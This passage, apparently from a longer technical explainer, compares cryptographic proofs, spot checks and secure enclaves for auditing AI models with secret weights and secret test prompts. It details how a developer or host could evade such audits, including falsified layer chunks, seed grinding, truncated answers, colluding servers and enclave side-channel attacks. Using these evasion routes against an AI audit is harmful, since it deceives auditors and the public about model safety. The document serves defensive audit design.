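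Both systems produce zero-knowledge proofs, which hide the weights. Solberg does not hide the weights but handles a much larger model. On a single Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 graphics processor, Sable proves a 4,096-token request to Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds for 6.4 cents. At that rate, 1,000 such requests would take 26 hours and cost $64, whereas the earlier estimate for secret sharing was two weeks for much shorter answers from a model with 7 billion weights. Each proof is about 135 megabytes, and a verifier can check it in 19 seconds on one processor core.

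Sable's proof covers the sampling as well as the arithmetic. The random seed depends on a number the client supplies, so the developer can't try many seeds. The proof also covers the stopping rule, so the developer can't cut off an answer just before the harmful part.

Without zero knowledge, though, every proof reveals a little about the committed weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model, and therefore recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public.

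FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, hides the weights and covers the largest model so far. Solberg describes its results on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion weights but uses only about 16 billion for each token. On one Nvidia H100, FlashProve handles texts of 1,024 tokens in batches of 24, at about 111 tokens per second. A batch takes less than four minutes, so 1,000 texts would take about two and a half hours. The overhead is still 70 to 95 times what running the model takes, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

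By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the token that follows the text, which would suit a multiple-choice test. An optional setting checks every token of an answer, but by a looser standard than requiring the model to rank each token first. FlashProve doesn't check the sampling, and an answer that the developer has cut short passes as a shorter answer.

#### Whole numbers again

Like secret sharing, these proofs apply to a whole-number copy of the model. The copy that Sable proves picks the same most likely token as the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B at only 86.3% of positions in a standard text. FlashProve's copy of Llama 4 Maverick disagrees with the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Test scores can still be close. Solberg's whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge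 and school mathematics. But individual answers can change, so a developer would ideally serve the same whole-number model that it proves.

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, tries to avoid this by proving answers from the ordinary floating-point service. In tests on five models, honest runs passed all of the about 3.8 million numerical checks. The method also proves that the provider used the system prompt it had committed to, without revealing the prompt. But proving one run of a Qwen model with only 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds of processor time, and Song has not yet proved that this version hides everything it should.

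### The developer still sees the prompts

To prove that a model gave a certain answer, the prover has to know every number in the computation, including the tokens of the prompt. In an audit, the prover is the developer. Zero knowledge protects the prover's secrets from the verifier, so it hides the weights from the auditor, but the developer still sees the prompts.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows how such an audit would work. The auditor and the developer first agree on what to measure, such as how likely the model is to refuse a set of requests. The developer commits to its weights before the auditor sends the test texts. The developer then runs the model on the texts and proves that the resulting score is correct. For a model with 13 billion weights, the main operations took 131 seconds to prove, and checking the proof took less than half a second.

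As in the commit-first audits described earlier, the developer can't prepare the audited model for the test, but the auditor needs new texts each time. An auditor whose biology prompts are a national secret could not use the method.

In exchange, a proof lets the auditor check the answers without trusting anyone. Two colluding servers can forge an authentication tag, but a developer cannot forge a proof even if other companies help. Anyone can also check the proof years later, without the weights, which makes it more useful than a tag in a public dispute.

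### Proving only some of the layers

*Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) reduces the work of proving by covering only part of each run. It divides the model into chunks, each smaller than a layer. The developer commits to the numbers that pass from each chunk to the next, and the auditor then chooses at random which chunks the developer must prove. The developer must always prove the first and last chunks, which connect the computation to the prompt and the answer.

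Lim and Yong ran this on Llama-2-70B, using a machine with two terabytes of memory and no graphics processor. The model had 163 chunks. Proving five of them (the first, the last and three chosen at random) took 21 minutes, and checking the proof took 46 seconds.

The guarantee is weak. If one of the 161 other chunks is false, three random choices find it with probability 3/161, or less than 2%. Suppose the developer falsifies one chunk in each of the 12 harmful answers from the running example, and the auditor draws a separate sample for each answer. The developer would still escape with probability

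(1 − 3/161)¹² ≈ 0.80.

The auditor would need 160 independent checks of the same kind of cheating for a 95% chance of catching it. Proving 20 random chunks instead of three would raise the chance of catching it in a single answer to about 12%.

The auditor also has to control the random choice of chunks. If the developer derived that choice by hashing its own commitments, it could falsify some chunks, see which were selected and try again if any of the false ones were among them. With eight false chunks and 20 random choices, the developer would need about three attempts on average to escape detection, and for GPT-2 each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. Lim and Yong therefore recommend that the auditor accept only one set of commitments for each request before supplying a fresh random number.

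These proofs are not zero-knowledge, so they might reveal something about the weights. The developer proves less but still sees the whole prompt.

### Checking a single path

In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) replace proofs of the arithmetic with random checks. The server commits to all the activations from a run. The client picks one of the output values at random and asks the server to reveal it, along with the activations and weights that produced it. The client redoes that calculation, then picks one of those activations at random and checks it the same way, working back to the input.

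In the tiny network from the beginning, the inputs are 1 and 2, the middle layer gives 0 and 4, and the output is 3 × 0 + 2 × 4 = 8. The client checks this sum and then one of the middle values, say the 4, which should be 2 × 1 + 1 × 2, but it doesn't check how the server got the 0.

A server that wanted to return 20 could exploit this by reporting a 4 instead of the 0, since 3 × 4 + 2 × 4 = 20. The client would catch the change only if its path went through that number, which happens half the time. In a real layer with thousands of activations, a path would rarely go through the one that was false.

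Anchuri and colleagues argue that a server running a different model would find it harder to escape the check. If two models behave very differently, many of their activations differ too, so almost any path leads to a calculation that doesn't fit the promised weights. In their experiments on image classifiers and Llama-2-7B, the check caught every substitute whose behaviour was very different. It also caught all the forged activations they tried, including some made by swapping logits and working backwards. But their formal guarantee doesn't cover forged activations, and it covers substitute models only if they behave very differently. It may not cover a smaller change, such as a brief retraining that makes the same model refuse biology questions.

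The server's extra work takes milliseconds, compared with minutes for a full proof. But each check reveals all the weights that lead into one activation. A developer who wants to keep its weights secret would object, especially over thousands of checks. Anchuri and colleagues suggest adding zero knowledge, which would make the method slower.

#### Two servers that compete

Anchuri and colleagues also describe a version in which two servers each run the whole model. If the servers return the same answer, the client accepts it. If one returns "Sure" and the other "Sorry", the client looks for the first step on which they disagree.

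Each server commits to its results after every step. The client compares the results from the halfway point. If they match, the disagreement starts later, and otherwise it starts earlier, so each comparison halves the part left to search. For a computation with a billion steps, about 30 comparisons narrow the dispute to a single step, such as one multiplication. The client then does that step itself and learns which server was wrong.

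Like secret sharing, this method relies on two organisations, but it protects only the correctness of the answer, and only if at least one of the competing servers is honest. If both return the same false answer, the client has no dispute to settle, and tags fail in the same situation. Each server has the complete weights and the complete prompt, so one dishonest employee at either organisation can steal them. In secret sharing, a thief needs the shares from both servers.

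This method is faster because two ordinary runs of the model and an occasional search for a disagreement take far less computing than one run on shares. However, both servers must produce exactly the same numbers, or honest servers would end up in disputes over rounding. The method would suit two companies that host the same open model, but a developer with secret weights would have to give a full copy to a competitor.

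### Enclaves

An enclave can keep both the weights and the prompts secret at close to normal speed. The model runs unencrypted inside the chip, while everything that leaves it, including data in memory, is encrypted.

Both sides need to know which program the enclave is running before they send it anything. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how they find out:

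1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key and publishes a certificate for it.
2. When the enclave starts, it hashes each layer of its software, from the firmware to the evaluation program, and signs the hashes.
3. The developer and the auditor each check the signature and compare the hashes with those of the software they have agreed on. They also send the enclave a fresh random number to include in its report, so that nobody can replay an old one.
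4. If everything matches, each side sends its secrets through an encrypted connection that only this enclave can read.

The 2024 rehearsal by Anthropic, the UK institute and OpenMined tested GPT-2 on five rows of data. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that agreeing on the code and running it took 28 minutes with everyone on the same call. Transferring the data and running the model took only 71 seconds of that. The outside researcher could also see the model's whole architecture, a problem the rehearsal left unsolved.

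#### The first evaluation with real secrets

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced two evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model, in which both the model's weights and the test prompts were secret. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested the model with prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks. The prompts covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI safety institute then used its own unpublished prompts to look for outputs that would be harmful in Singapore.

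According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers. AVERI's staff themselves decrypted and judged the answers. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) of Google DeepMind suggest using the method for cybersecurity tests and for evaluations by governments.

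The model ran on a single Nvidia H100 in Google's cloud. Trask and colleagues give the overhead as less than 5%. They took this figure from a 2023 Nvidia blog post and did not measure it themselves. Even if the true figure were several times higher, an enclave would add much less overhead than secret sharing.

A developer may not want to show an auditor the code that runs its model, but hidden code could copy the prompts and send them out. Under the planned design, each side could black out parts of its code, and the enclave would make sure that the hidden parts used only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data anywhere.

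In practice this did not fully work, because Gemini depends on some of Google's own functions, and replacing them all with public ones would have taken too much engineering. As a result, some of the code could not be inspected and was not limited to the approved list. Trask and colleagues write that AVERI knew this and accepted it.

They report two other weaknesses. Outsiders could not rebuild all of the enclave's system software from its source code and confirm that the hashes matched, because the build uses private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and checked the enclave's report, so the company that owned the model and operated the cloud also vouched for the enclave. AVERI's prompts were better protected than in an ordinary test, but AVERI still had to trust Google not to vouch for a machine whose data Google could read.

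A second cloud company could host the enclave and have someone else check the enclave's reports. The developer would then have to send its encrypted weights to a machine it does not control. Whoever hosts the enclave can also switch it off.

Enclaves can support tests of a model's internals as well as its outputs. Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts enclaves, describes tests by the think tank Pour Demain in which an auditor's tools recorded and changed a model's activations inside an enclave. The overhead was 33 to 38%.

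### When the hardware fails

The secrecy of an enclave depends on the company that made the chip. If a chip's signing key leaked, or if the manufacturer certified a false one, someone could make an ordinary computer pass as an enclave. They could then read the auditor's prompts and the developer's weights, and sign false answers. Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud company would normally need the manufacturer's help to do this, and that the two have little reason to cooperate against a customer.

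Attackers have also found ways around genuine hardware. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which describes a prototype for running safety benchmarks in enclaves, lists three kinds:

- In a side-channel attack, the host infers secrets from things it can observe, such as how long operations take.
- In an active attack, the host interferes with the enclave while it runs.
- In memory aliasing, tampered memory makes two addresses refer to the same place, which can give the host a way into protected data.

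The usual response is to fix the flaw and stop accepting reports from older versions. The hashes in an enclave's report show which version it runs, so an auditor can reject reports from anything older than a certain version. Trask and colleagues add that the manufacturer's lowest-level software is the same for every customer, which makes it hard for a cloud operator to weaken it for one victim.

Updates protect later audits but can't undo a theft that has already happened. One broken chip also exposes both sides' secrets. However, stealing from an enclave takes technical skill, while two colluding hosts only need to copy a file.

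Larger models bring further risks because they need many chips. When *Attestable Audits* appeared in 2025, enclaves could not yet span several graphics processors. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips also encrypt the connections between processors, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that protected models run at almost normal speed with the right settings. But Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between processors in a cluster could reveal something about the model.

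### Combining the methods

An enclave would make a good dealer for secret sharing. It would generate the keys and send them to two servers elsewhere, but never receive a masked number. Someone who broke into it would get only random material, which is useless without data from one of the servers. VIGOR-DFA's circuits sit beside the servers and can read the data. The enclave's signed report would also show that it ran the correct key generator, so an outside dealer could no longer make a wrong answer pass by supplying bad keys. The enclave would not reduce the amount of key material, though.

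An auditor could use proofs to check an enclave's answers. The auditor would run all 1,000 prompts in the enclave, then pick 200 at random and reveal them to the developer, which would have to prove the model's answers to them. If someone had falsified the 12 harmful answers, there would be about a 93% chance that the sample included at least one of them. At FlashProve's speed, proving 200 texts of up to 1,024 tokens would take about half an hour. The auditor could not reuse the 200 revealed prompts but could reuse the other 800. The enclave would have to run the same whole-number model as the proof, because otherwise its honest answers would sometimes differ from the proven ones.

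Proofs are most useful for showing that the audited model is the one that serves the public. The auditor can run its secret prompts in an enclave or on secret shares, and check that the weights match the developer's published commitment. Later it can send ordinary requests to the public service from disguised accounts, as in *IMMACULATE*, and ask the developer to prove that some of the answers came from the weights in that commitment. It doesn't matter that the developer sees these requests, because it sees every user's requests anyway.

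The table compares the main methods when the developer's weights are secret.

| Method | Does the auditor see the weights? | Does the developer see the prompts? | Who must be trusted? | Cost | Largest model shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret-shared evaluation | No | No | The servers not to collude, and usually a dealer | About 73 times an ordinary run, plus key delivery; more with protection against cheating | 13 billion weights, without that protection |
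| Zero-knowledge proof (FlashProve) | No | Yes | The developer not to reuse the prompts | 70 to 95 times an ordinary run | 400.7 billion weights, with 16 billion used per token |
| Proof without zero knowledge (Sable) | About 20,000 proofs would leak them | Yes | The developer not to reuse the prompts | 41 to 50 times an ordinary run | 32 billion weights |
| Proofs of a few random chunks | The proofs may reveal something about them | Yes | The developer not to reuse the prompts | 21 minutes to prove 5 of 163 chunks | 70 billion weights |
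| Checks along a random path | Some of them | Yes | The developer not to reuse the prompts or forge activations off the path | Milliseconds | 7 billion weights |
| Enclave | No | No | The chip's manufacturer, and whoever checks the enclave's report | Less than 5% extra, according to Nvidia | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on one graphics processor |
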